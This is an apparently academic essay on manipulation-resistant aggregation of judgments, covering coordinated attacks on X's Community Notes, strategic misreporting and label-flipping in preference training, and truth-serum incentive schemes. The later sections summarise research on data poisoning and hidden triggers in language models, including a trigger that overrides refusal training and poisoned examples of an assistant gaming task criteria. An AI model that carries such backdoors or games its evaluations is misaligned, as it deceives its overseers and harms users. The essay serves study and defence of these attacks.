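There is some evidence that people respond to this incentive. It comes from Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The raters are judging helpfulness, not right and wrong, but X combines their judgments into one verdict per note and publishes both the ratings and the code. The algorithm models the rating that rater *u* gives to note *n* as

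μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the overall average, iᵤ is the rater's leniency, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale that mostly captures political leaning. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for who rated it. X publishes the note if iₙ reaches 0.4 and the note's leaning isn't too strong. A note that pleases only one side isn't published, because shared leaning accounts for its high ratings in the model. Researchers call this a bridging algorithm.

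In September 2022, the company began scoring raters by how often they agreed with the eventual verdict on each note. New volunteers need a high enough score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructed raters' positions before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and the raters still on that side moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes both before and after, the correlation between their ratings and how well the notes matched their leaning fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also received fewer notes than other topics.

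People who had been rating before the change shifted more than newcomers did, which suggests that the new scores affected how people rated and not just who rated. But Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, right at the researchers' cutoff, and that may also have affected how people rated.

Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method predicts each rating from the note's quality, the rater's leniency and how closely the rater's leaning matches the note's. It then gives more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to the predictions, so a rater whose errors have a quarter of the variance gets four times the weight. A rater who always dissents in the same way keeps their influence, which makes the method fairer to sincere minorities. It also predicted new ratings better than X's own algorithm did. But it seems a poor defence against a disciplined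 faction, because a script that marks down every note from one side is extremely consistent. If the designer has trusted reference judgments, comparing judges with those instead of with one another would avoid this weakness.

### A simulated attack on Community Notes

Nobody knows which notes on X are truly helpful or which raters are honest, so researchers can't use real data to measure how many bad raters it takes to defeat the Community Notes algorithm. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, simulated both the notes and the raters instead. They gave each note a true helpfulness and leaning, and each rater a true leniency and leaning, then generated ratings using the same formula as the algorithm, with some randomness. Each data set had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, with the mix of ratings and the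 number per note and per rater matched to real data from X. They then ran X's published code on the simulated ratings.

The two main error measures are the suppression rate, which is the share of truly helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and the pollution rate, which is the share of published notes that are unhelpful. In a small test in which all 2,000 raters rated all 2,000 notes, the suppression rate was 1.3% and the pollution rate was 7%. With realistically thin coverage and no bad raters, both rose to between 30% and 40%. The two tests also used somewhat different mixes of notes, so thin coverage may not explain the whole difference.

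Truong and colleagues then added two kinds of bad raters. Indiscriminate ones rate unhelpful notes normally but reverse their ratings of any note good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this every time, both error rates reached 100%, so the algorithm published no helpful notes and everything it did publish was unhelpful. Bad raters who did so only about 70% of the time had to make up more than 20% of all raters to have the same effect.

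When about 20% of raters were bad raters who coordinated to mark down helpful notes from one side only, they suppressed every helpful note on that side. The share of that side's notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to 1%, while the other side's notes were almost unaffected. The share of bad raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes ranged from 5% to 19%, depending on how polarised the raters were and whether they favoured one side's notes when choosing what to rate. The algorithm was most resistant when raters were unpolarised and chose notes without regard to side.

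To exclude bad raters, X's algorithm ignores anyone who matches the verdict on less than two thirds of notes. In the simulations, this filter removed most indiscriminate bad raters until they made up about 12% of all raters. Above that share, they changed the verdicts, so their ratings began to match them. When bad raters coordinated, most of the people the filter removed were honest.

Truong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the failure of this filter. That can explain only part of it, because switching the filter off made little difference to the results. The high bar for publication probably matters too, since a system that requires broad support, like a two-thirds rule, is easy to block. The simulated attackers only tried to block notes, and they barely changed the share of unhelpful notes that got published.

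These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to X or to a moral survey, because the simulated attackers can tell exactly which notes are helpful and all disagreement runs along one dimension. The thresholds for indiscriminate raters come from a single run at each setting, although the coordinated attack was repeated 100 times. Truong and colleagues regard the simulation as the easiest test the algorithm could face, since the algorithm's assumptions are true in it. The simulation is also too easy on the algorithm because it matches raters to notes at random, apart from the preference for one side, so attackers can't gather on the few notes they most want to remove.

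### What factions have done on X

Real attackers concentrate on particular notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets from the Conservative Party and its candidates, and an unusually high proportion of those notes later disappeared. Five accounts are a negligible share of X's raters but may be a large share of those who rate a note in its first hours. Indicator couldn't establish who ran the accounts. It found that their objections were sometimes right and that some of the notes they opposed stayed up.

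A faction can also recruit voters. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to vote down a note on one of its owner's posts. The note had earned "helpful" status about three hours after the original post and lost it within about a day. CJR found at least 20 similar appeals from this channel and one other. It is hard to know how many subscribers complied, or whether the note would have lost its status anyway.

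Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that of the 43,782 notes that X displayed, 30.2% later disappeared. Once a note appeared, people whose past ratings resembled its writer's rated it more favourably, and people with opposed rating records rated it less favourably. The opposed group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without that group's later ratings, the notes that had disappeared gained the most.

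That supports the idea that a small group can decide the outcome, though removing a note's critics would raise its score in any case. Chuai and colleagues also say their data can't distinguish coordinated manipulation from ordinary partisan disagreement.

X didn't answer requests for comment from Indicator or CJR. Its most relevant public step came before Truong and colleagues published their simulations. In May 2025, according to BetaNews' *X uses 'robustness update' to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), X began to detect raters whose votes are suspiciously correlated and to stop those votes from helping a note reach "helpful" status. As described, this prevents a faction from promoting a note, but the simulated and reported attacks all tried to suppress one.

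*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) describes a newer approach that first compares the distribution of ratings on each item with the distribution expected from honest raters, then checks which accounts repeatedly appear where the two differ. In one test, fake ratings changed the shape of the distribution but not its average. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection, two versions of the method scored 0.91 and 0.97, while methods based on averages or on how often accounts took part did no better than guessing.

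It is hard to know how honest ratings in a moral survey would be spread. A designer can estimate the spread for restaurant ratings from thousands of similar restaurants, but a new moral question has no such history. A cluster of similar ratings could come from a paid campaign or from a religious community whose members all sincerely condemn the same act. The designer could compare the ratings with those from a separate random sample of the public, answering the same question by invitation only.

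## Moral rules trained into large models

Unlike the car in the Moral Machine method, a chatbot has no short list of moral weights that a designer could read, average or put to a vote. Its moral rule lies somewhere in billions of numbers, called parameters, which also hold its grammar and its chemistry. Developers shape that rule partly through preference training, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback. Judges see a prompt with two possible answers and click on the better one. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives every answer *y* a score r(y). Under this model, a judge prefers *y* to *z* with probability

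σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

This curve has nearly the same shape as the one in the Moral Machine method. Finally, the developer adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot directly from the clicks.

Developers normally pool the raters' clicks and fit the model without regard to who made each one. An and Du point out that the training objective acts as an aggregation rule, even though nobody takes a vote.

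### Pooled clicks as a points system

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting method in which each voter ranks all the options and an option gets a point for every option ranked below it. This holds if judges compare every pair of answers equally often, there are many comparisons, and the model can give each answer its own score.

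The reason is short. Let p(a, b) be the share of judges who prefer answer *a* to answer *b*, and count each answer as tying with itself. The scores that fit best satisfy, for every *a*,

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b)

If the left side were smaller, the model would predict too few wins for *a*, and raising r(a) would improve the fit. The left side grows with r(a), so an answer that wins more of its comparisons gets a higher score.

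A Borda count rewards judges for pretending to dislike a strong rival to their favorite answer. Suppose a user asks what to do about a friend who stole from work, and the possible answers are to report the friend, talk to the friend first, or blackmail the friend. Of 100 judges, 60 prefer reporting, 40 prefer talking, and all rank blackmail last. The table shows what share of its comparisons each answer wins.

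| | Report | Talk | Blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| The 40 claim to prefer blackmail to reporting | 60% | 70% | 20% |
| Both groups put blackmail second | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The 40 judges get the result they want by lying about a pair that doesn't include their favourite. They could not have done this in a majority vote between reporting and talking. If there were three respectable answers, each the favourite of a third of the judges, and every judge ranked blackmail second, blackmail would win two thirds of its comparisons and come first.

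Siththaranjan and colleagues take the incentive to misreport from research on Borda voting and don't test whether paid raters act on it. The judges in their example are honest. A college-advice chatbot learns from customers, most of whom come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grants out, although poorer students lose far more than the others gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how much the judge cares. A badly affected minority therefore has a sympathetic motive for exaggerating.

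One proposed reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that developers can see where judges disagree. When answers were scored by the bottom 1% of that range, the model rated the harmful answer higher on 13% of adversarial prompts, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model. In a moral dispute, though, any group bigger than 1% of the judges could presumably lower an answer's score with this cautious scoring.

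### When the chatbot doesn't always pick the winner

Whether a judge can gain by rating a rival answer dishonestly low depends on how the chatbot uses the scores. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that faces two-way choices and picks each option with the probability that the scores imply. They assume that a judge's satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, that the model meets the same mix of choices in training and in use, and that judges' clicks are perfectly consistent. Under these assumptions, pooled training has the same expected effect as picking a judge at random for each choice and doing what that judge says, so it is strategyproof, meaning that no judge can gain by misreporting.

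The same equation explains both results. Its left side is also the number of times such a model picks *a* when each pair comes up once. With the three answers above, the model recommends reporting 53% of the time and talking 47% when all the judges click honestly. When the 40 judges lie, it still recommends talking 47% of the time, but reporting, their second choice, falls to 40%, and blackmail, their last choice, rises from 0 to 13%.

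Real chatbots fall somewhere in between. The penalty for straying from earlier behaviour keeps their answers varied. The weaker that penalty is, the more a chatbot concentrates on the top-scoring answer, and the more a judge gains by ranking a rival to their preferred answer lower than they think it deserves.

### One judge against the rest

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues, studies developers who record which judge made each choice. Each judge has a list of weights, as in the Moral Machine method, and the developer wants the behaviour that satisfies the judges most on average.

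In a small example, one judge cares only about honesty and another only about kindness. A balanced answer has 0.5 units of each, and a blunt answer has 0.75 of honesty and none of kindness. When the judges' scores are added, the balanced answer wins 1 to 0.75. If the first judge claims to dislike kindness as much as they like honesty, the kindness weights cancel and the blunt answer wins 0.75 to 0.5. A similar lie works against a method that tries to protect the least satisfied judge.

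The damage can be much worse when the lie concerns something nobody cares about. Suppose ten judges each give accuracy a weight of 0.1, and an eleventh cares only about flattery. One answer has 0.9 units of accuracy. The other has 0.01 of flattery and 0.95 of formal tone, which matters to no one. If the eleventh judge claims to give formal tone a weight of 1, the second answer wins by 0.95 to 0.9, though its true value to all eleven judges together is 0.01. In the paper's general version, almost all the value is lost. The lie works only because the liar claims a weight as large as everyone else's combined. Scaling all the judges' weights to the same length would therefore defeat this lie, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to lie, as the analysis of averaged vectors showed.

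With *k* judges, the worst-case total satisfaction under any strategyproof method is at most 1/*k* of the best possible. Suppose each of 100 judges gets 1 point from a different favourite answer, 0.99 from a shared compromise, and practically nothing from any other answer. The compromise is worth 99 points in total and any favourite about 1. But if judges may hold any ranking, then by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem the only strategyproof methods are dictatorships and rules confined to two fixed answers. A dictator picks their own favourite, and a rule confined to two answers can miss the compromise. Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help, because every favourite is equally bad for the other 99 judges. This example is more realistic than most worst cases, since people who disagree about the ideal answer to a moral question often find the same compromise nearly as good.

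### A median for preference training

Kleine Buening and colleagues escape this limit by assuming that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently. The chatbot could then be as honest as possible at any level of kindness. Their method, the pessimistic median, has four steps:

1. Estimate each judge's weights from that judge's own clicks.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the region of weights that the clicks don't rule out.
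3. Pick one point from every judge's region and take the median on each feature. Repeating this for all possible picks gives a set of possible medians.
4. Score each way the chatbot could behave by its value under the least favourable of those medians, and choose the behaviour with the highest score.

Suppose first that the developer knows the reported weights exactly. If the levels of the features are independent, the best behaviour has as much as possible of every feature with a positive median and as little as possible of every feature with a negative one. The size of the median no longer matters, so the method is a majority vote on each feature. A judge who wants more kindness can't get it by reporting a wish for less. A judge's best report is the same whatever the other judges' weights are, so uncertainty about those weights doesn't change it.

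Uncertainty about the judge's own weights does matter. After a limited number of clicks, a judge who mildly favours kindness may look as if they oppose it, and exaggerating could make that mistake less likely. The proof limits the possible gain to roughly

κ√(d/n)

for *d* features and *n* comparisons per judge, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The factor κ is large if the judge's comparisons tell the developer little about some way the chatbot might behave. They have to cover every possible behaviour, and not just the best one, because a lie could push the chatbot anywhere.

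The accuracy guarantee is weaker than it looks. With k judges, d features and n comparisons per judge, the loss in average satisfaction is at most √(d/k) + k√(d/n), ignoring constants and coverage. For 100 judges and 23 features, each judge would need to make 230,000 comparisons to reduce the second term to 1, though the true loss may be far smaller than the bound. The first term assumes that the median approaches the mean as more judges join, which is true if views are spread symmetrically. But if 60% of judges give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +10, the mean is 3.4 and the median stays at −1 however many judges there are.

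### Do moral judgments fit the assumptions?

The hardest assumption to accept is that features are independent. An answer to a dying patient can't always be completely frank and comforting, and when features compete, judges can again benefit from lying. Suppose the chatbot can give only the balanced or the blunt answer from before, and three judges have weights for honesty and kindness of (1, 0.4), (0.4, 1) and (0.5, 0.2). The medians are 0.5 and 0.4, so the balanced answer wins by 0.45 to 0.375, but the first judge slightly prefers the blunt one. If this judge claims not to care about kindness, the median weight for kindness falls to 0.2 and the blunt answer wins by 0.375 to 0.35.

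The method also needs a fixed list of features whose effects add up. Most people think a lie counts against an answer but make an exception for a lie that saves a life. A developer can add a feature for that exception but has to think of the exception first. In a large model, the features may also change during training, so judges may influence which features the model uses as well as how it weights them.

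The proof covers a judge who clicks as someone with different weights would, but not one who chooses each false click separately after working out its effect. It also assumes each judge is one person acting alone, so it doesn't cover vote trading or multiple accounts.

### Many parameters and few poisoned examples

A saboteur doesn't need an incentive, so it matters how many bad examples it takes to steer a model. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) shows that surprisingly few can be enough for a linear model with many parameters, even if the developer uses robust training.

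At each training step, each example produces a suggested change to the model's parameters. Standard training averages these changes. Robust training either takes their geometric median, which gives each change equal influence regardless of its size, or caps the size of each change before averaging.

In a linear model, an example's proposal always points along the features of its case, or directly against them. When there are *D* parameters and cases vary in every direction, a typical case is almost at right angles to the direction in which the model ought to move. Only about 1/√D of its pull goes the right way, which is a thousandth for a million parameters, and the rest mostly cancels out against other examples. *H* honest examples therefore pull the model in the right direction with a force of roughly H/√D. Contributors who write their own cases can line all of them up, so *P* poisoned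 examples pull with a force of *P*. Hoang's proof needs *P* to be at least 13H/√D, which is the same as

D ≥ 169 H²/P²

With one poisoned example for every hundred honest ones, poisoners can make training converge to any model they choose once the model has more than about 1.7 million parameters.

That figure isn't a safety limit for real systems. The theorem also requires H to be at least 6,272 × D × ln D, or about 150 billion honest examples at that size. A variant of the proof works with less data but needs more poisoned examples. With a billion honest examples, it needs about 87 million poisoned ones, or nearly nine per hundred honest ones. The theorem also assumes that cases vary equally in every direction, but real moral cases tend to resemble one another. And it shows only that training would stay at the poisoners' chosen model once it got there.

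Hoang's experiments suggest that the danger starts much earlier. With 5,000 honest examples and up to 5,000 parameters, two poisoned examples badly damaged a linear model, even though the training discarded the most extreme proposed changes to each parameter. However, the simulated poisoners could insert proposed changes directly, without writing examples that would produce them. As Hoang added features, the models first improved and then got worse, and the best number of features fell as the number of poisoned examples rose. A designer who expects sabotage may therefore get a better moral rule by ignoring some morally relevant details.

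### Labelling cases and writing them

Hoang's argument depends on contributors writing the cases as well as the labels. A judge who only labels can push the model forwards or backwards along the features of a given case, and that direction is nearly at right angles to the one the judge wants. Hoang estimates that false labels alone do √D times less harm, where D is the number of parameters, or about 1,300 times less for a model with 1.7 million. A dishonest judge then has about as much influence as an honest one, and the faction's share of the reports matters again, as it does under a median. The difference between writing cases and only labelling them is less clear if judges give exact numerical grades, because false grades on ordinary cases can be enough to keep a linear model at a false rule once training has reached it.

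A judge who can change only the labels can still steer a reward model, as Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) show in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*. They call this arguably the most realistic threat to preference training. The judge needs fewer false labels when the model has few features relative to the amount of data, because many different sets of false labels then produce the same reward model and the judge can use the smallest. Reducing the number of features therefore protects against people who write cases, but it may make attacks easier for people who only label them.

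One defence relies on some comparisons having more influence than others. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, study models in which reversing a click changes the training step by an amount that depends only on how much the two answers differ. A developer can therefore calculate that amount in advance, without knowing which clicks are false. If at most *K* clicks are false, the developer can drop the *K* most influential comparisons, or give them less weight.

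Dropping these comparisons reduces accuracy somewhat even when every judge is honest. In Yang and colleagues' general bound, the resulting error is at least as large as the most that *K* false clicks could have caused without any defence. Dropping them therefore helps only if the model would learn much the same thing from the remaining comparisons. It may not for moral judgments, because two very different answers, such as one that admits a mistake and one that hides it, often provide the clearest evidence of what judges value.

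In practice, labelling and writing overlap. A judge who types a prompt and then chooses between two replies controls part of the case. This gives developers more realistic conversations, but it also lets a faction decide what the conversations are about.

Hoang suggests pooling each contributor's examples before combining contributors, so that a faction's influence depends on how many people it has rather than how much they write. Pooling also makes each honest contributor's proposal point more reliably in the right direction. Hoang conjectures that if everyone supplies 100 examples, the number of parameters at which poisoners take over rises about a hundredfold. This protection would be weaker if honest contributors held different moral views.

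### Hidden triggers in large models

All of these proofs concern linear models or closely related ones. Hoang treats neural networks only informally, and *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), which analyses contributors who add their own comparisons, leaves open whether its results extend beyond such models. For large language models, the evidence comes from experiments, mostly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

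Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They planted documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents weren't enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

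Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an already trained model to refuse harmful requests, while poisoned examples taught it to comply when a trigger was present. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

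The median's resistance depends on a faction's share of the reports, and these results probably fit that pattern, because the trigger almost never appears in the clean data. The poisoners therefore supply practically all the reports on what to do when it does appear, just as a faction can dominate a case that few other judges have graded. Changing the model's general moral standard would be harder, because thousands of honest examples would contradict the change. Souly and colleagues didn't test that, and their results give no reason to think that 250 documents could change what a chatbot ordinarily says about lying or theft.

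More honest data may make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on poisoned examples that had almost no effect alone, then added clean examples of the same kind without the trigger. In one experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples alone never made a model answer in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the trigger was present and never when it was absent. When they kept the total at 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

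They explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears with the same task, so training can't separate their effects and mostly links the odd behaviour to the task. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger or the odd behaviour, so training links the behaviour to the trigger instead. Removing the trigger from the poisoned examples eliminated the effect, which also required a minimum number of poisoned examples.

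One of the experiments involved conduct closer to morality, with poisoned examples that showed an assistant gaming the criteria for low-stakes tasks under an instruction that asked only for a passing grade. A model with 8 billion parameters trained only on these examples gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. When only a fifth of the training examples were poisoned and the rest were ordinary good answers, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under a normal instruction, the rate hardly changed.

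A developer who vets contributors by training a separate trial model on each person's data could therefore approve a batch that becomes harmful when combined with everyone else's. Clarke and colleagues studied only small models, and the size of the effect varied from run to run. But if larger models behave the same way, developers will have to test each batch in combination with the rest of the training data and guess which feature of a prompt might trigger the hidden behaviour.

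## Paying or scoring judges for honesty without an answer key

Most of the defences so far change how a designer combines reports or which reports count. A designer can also keep a rule that is easy to manipulate, such as the mean or least squares, and pay judges in a way that makes honesty their most profitable choice. But nobody can see what a judge believes, so the payment has to depend on something else.

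### Scoring forecasts

With forecasts, an event eventually shows who was right. Suppose an expert reports a probability *p* that a transplant patient will survive for five years. The designer later charges the expert (1 − *p*)² if the patient survives and *p*² if not. An expert who really believes the probability is *b* expects to pay

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The report affects only the last term, which is smallest when *p* equals *b*. If *b* is 70%, an honest expert expects to pay 0.21, while one who claims certainty expects to pay 0.30. A payment formula that makes honesty the best choice in this way is called a proper scoring rule.

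No later event shows whether it was right to give a kidney to one patient rather than another. Schoenegger (2021) points out in *Experimental Philosophy and the Incentivisation Challenge* that researchers can't grade the answers to any survey of moral or philosophical intuitions for the same reason. People who answer online surveys for a living also earn most by clicking through quickly. Paying judges for matching the majority would give them a reason to concentrate, but also a reason to hide unpopular views.

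### Paying judges for predicting one another

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, proposed peer prediction, which scores each judge against another judge's report instead of an answer key. Suppose judges are asked whether it is wrong for a doctor to hide a terminal diagnosis from a patient at the family's request. Judges who think it is wrong expect 40% of the other judges to call it wrong, while judges who think it is permissible expect only 20% to do so.

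If the designer knows these two figures, each report implies a forecast. A judge who reports "wrong" is in effect forecasting a 40% chance that another judge, picked at random, will also report "wrong". The designer scores that forecast against the other judge's actual report, using the same squared penalty as before. If everyone else is honest, the expected penalties are:

| What the judge believes | Penalty for reporting "wrong" | Penalty for reporting "permissible" |
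| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Permissible | 0.20 | 0.16 |

Both kinds of judge do better by reporting honestly. If judges were instead paid for matching another judge, those who think the act is wrong would do better to lie, because they expect 60% of the others to say "permissible".

The weakness is that the designer has to know what each kind of judge expects. For restaurant reviews, the designer may be able to learn this from thousands of earlier ratings, but it is hard to see how anyone could know it for a new moral question.

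### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed asking the judges for their expectations instead. Under his method, the Bayesian truth serum, each judge answers the question and also predicts what share of the panel will give each answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score of an answer as

log (share of judges who gave the answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

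The geometric mean of *n* predictions is the *n*th root of their product. An answer scores well if it is more common than the panel predicted. The full method also scores the predictions for accuracy, which gives judges a reason to predict carefully.

Suppose that 30 of 100 judges say that hiding the diagnosis is wrong and predict that 40% of the panel will say so. The other 70 say it is permissible and predict that 20% will call it wrong.

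| Answer | Actual share | Geometric mean of predictions | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | 30% | 24.6% | +0.20 |
| Permissible | 70% | 73.4% | −0.05 |

The minority answer scores better here, but nobody knew that when the judges chose their answers. Each judge has reason to expect their own view to be surprisingly common. A judge who thinks the act is wrong expects 40% to agree, but expects the predictions to average about 26% because those who disagree will guess lower. A judge who thinks it is permissible expects 80% to agree and the predictions to average about 76%. Both therefore expect the honest answer to score above zero and the other answer below it.

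This guarantee is weaker than the median's, because honesty is a judge's best policy only if the judge expects the others to be honest too.

### Do judges treat their own view as evidence?

The argument assumes that judges take their own opinion as a sign of what other people think, and there is good evidence that people do this. Weaver and Prelec cite a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who were willing gave higher estimates of how many others would be.

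Beyond this general tendency, Prelec's proof assumes that all judges start from the same beliefs about the population, and that judges who give the same answer make the same predictions. Weaver and Prelec concede that the predictions of like-minded people vary considerably in practice. The proof also assumes a large panel, but that seems to matter less, since in one of their experiments the scores favoured honest answers at every panel size from about 10 to 36.

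The assumption about shared beliefs can fail badly for a moral minority that knows how small it is. Suppose 3% of judges think it is wrong to kill animals for food and correctly predict that 3% of judges hold this view, while everyone else predicts 10%. The minority's answer scores −1.17 and the majority's scores +0.07. Any member of the minority who realises that others overestimate its size can expect to earn more by lying. If everybody knew the true figure, both answers would score zero and nobody would have a financial reason to be honest or dishonest.

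### Agreeing on an empty answer

Judges can also get around these payments by all giving the same answer without thinking about the question. Under peer prediction, if everybody reports "permissible", each judge's penalty is only 0.04, compared with the 0.16 or 0.24 that honest judges expect. Under the full truth serum, the panel's scores add up to zero, so judges can't all gain by coordinating, but they don't lose anything and they save the effort of reading the cases.

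A lie can score higher than the truth when many people tell it, even if they didn't coordinate. Weaver and Prelec asked people which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones, and paid one group extra for each item they claimed to know. The researchers then calculated truth-serum scores for that group, though these scores did not affect its pay. Claiming to recognise an invented item scored +0.23 on average, compared with +0.08 for admitting ignorance.

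If judges answer many cases, a designer can pay them based on how often they agree on the same case, minus how often they give matching answers to different cases. If honest judges agree on the same case 80% of the time and give matching answers to two different cases 50% of the time, they earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Judges who always say "permissible" earn 1 − 1 = 0.

This repair prevents the laziest kind of coordination but not a cleverer kind. If half the acts are illegal and all the judges condemn exactly those, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, more than they would earn by thinking about each case. The payment rewards any standard that judges can apply consistently, and a crude public standard is often easier to apply that way than a judge's own conscience.

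*Collective Revelation* describes a mechanism that rewards experts for honesty without needing a known answer, and adjusts for some being better informed than others. Its example is estimating how common a disease is, which is hard to measure but has a true value. For a moral question, the designer would have to decide what being better informed means before making that adjustment.

### Factions that care more about the rule than the money

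Payments deter a lie only if the judge loses more money by lying than the lie's effect is worth to them. In a large panel, the amount needed per judge can be small. Suppose the designer uses the mean of 1,000 reports and a judge would pay $5 to raise it by one point. Exaggerating by 40 points raises the mean by 0.04 points, which is worth 20 cents to that judge. A scoring method that makes the lie cost the judge $1 is enough to prevent it.

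If 300 judges with the same view agree to exaggerate by 40 points each, the mean rises by 12 points. That is worth $60 to each of them, so they will give up $1 each to do it. A purely self-interested member still does better by quietly reporting honestly while the others lie, so the payment makes the agreement harder to keep. But it won't stop a group whose members are loyal to a cause, or one person with 300 accounts.

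A faction may not even lose money. If the designer pays only for answers, not predictions, members can make their answer look surprisingly common by predicting that almost nobody will give it. Suppose 20 of 100 judges predict 1% for their own answer while everyone else predicts 30%. The geometric mean of the predictions falls from 30% to about 15%, which raises the answer's score by 0.68. Scoring the predictions penalizes members who use this trick.

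People with unpopular views may also care more about privacy than about a bonus. Weaver and Prelec point out that a survey is hard to keep anonymous when payments depend on the answers, and that anonymity may do more for honesty when the subject carries a stigma.

### What the experiments found

The strongest evidence for the truth serum comes from questions where researchers can catch people lying. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which were invented. The researchers told some participants that a scoring method rewarded honesty and that the top-scoring third would each receive $25. They also offered some participants 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. In a second experiment, 117 people saw their earnings after each item, and the extra payment for claiming to recognise an item was 25 cents.

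| Invented items that people claimed to recognise | First experiment | Second experiment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No incentive either way | 20% | 24% |
| Paid to claim recognition | 42% | 55% |
| Truth serum | 14% | 13% |
| Truth serum and paid to claim recognition | 14% | 16% |

The truth serum almost cancelled the effect of the bribe, but Weaver and Prelec had set the payments so that honesty was worth more. In the first experiment, a participant could gain about $4.17 by claiming to know everything, while the expected bonus for honesty was $8.33. A designer facing a real faction doesn't know how large the competing reward is, and so can't be sure that the honesty bonus exceeds it.

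The promise that honesty pays might have made people more honest whatever the formula. To test this, Weaver and Prelec paid 27 people by the same formula without explaining the payments or asking for honesty. False claims became less common as the survey went on, and in the last quarter they were significantly rarer than among people in the earlier experiment who had no incentive either way. But the payments came from scores already calculated in that experiment, so these 27 people couldn't distort them by lying together.

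Weaver and Prelec also compared the truth serum with a signed oath to tell the truth, while paying both groups 15 cents for each item they claimed to know. People who took the oath claimed to recognise 52% of the invented items, and those under the truth serum claimed to recognise 21%.

Their last experiment came closest to a moral question. In it, 114 people voted on whether everyone in the study should donate $4 to a US agency that funds the arts. Support was 44% when the vote was real and 76% when it was hypothetical. With the truth serum, support in a hypothetical vote was 47%, or 50% among people who had practised with the scoring first. The groups were small, averaging fewer than 30 people, but the results suggest that the payments can reduce the temptation to look generous when it costs nothing.

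The evidence is much weaker for moral opinions. Schoenegger gave 402 people seven questions from published philosophy experiments, including whether torture is permissible and whether somebody is morally responsible for an act. The pattern of answers changed under the truth serum on four of the seven questions, but not on torture or moral responsibility. A different statistical test showed no significant change on any question.

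Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated the study with 706 people after publishing their analysis plan. They found no significant difference between the truth serum and ordinary payment on any of the seven questions. Their study could easily have missed a small effect, and on one question, about modesty, the result narrowly missed the significance threshold they had set (*p* = 0.007006 against 0.007).

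This failure to replicate is a reason to doubt that the truth serum improves ordinary moral surveys. It is weak evidence about strategic judges, though, because nobody in either study had anything to gain by lying about torture. If most people were already answering honestly, an incentive for honesty could not have changed much. A better test would be to tell judges that their answers will set a rule they care about, then compare their reports with and without the payments.

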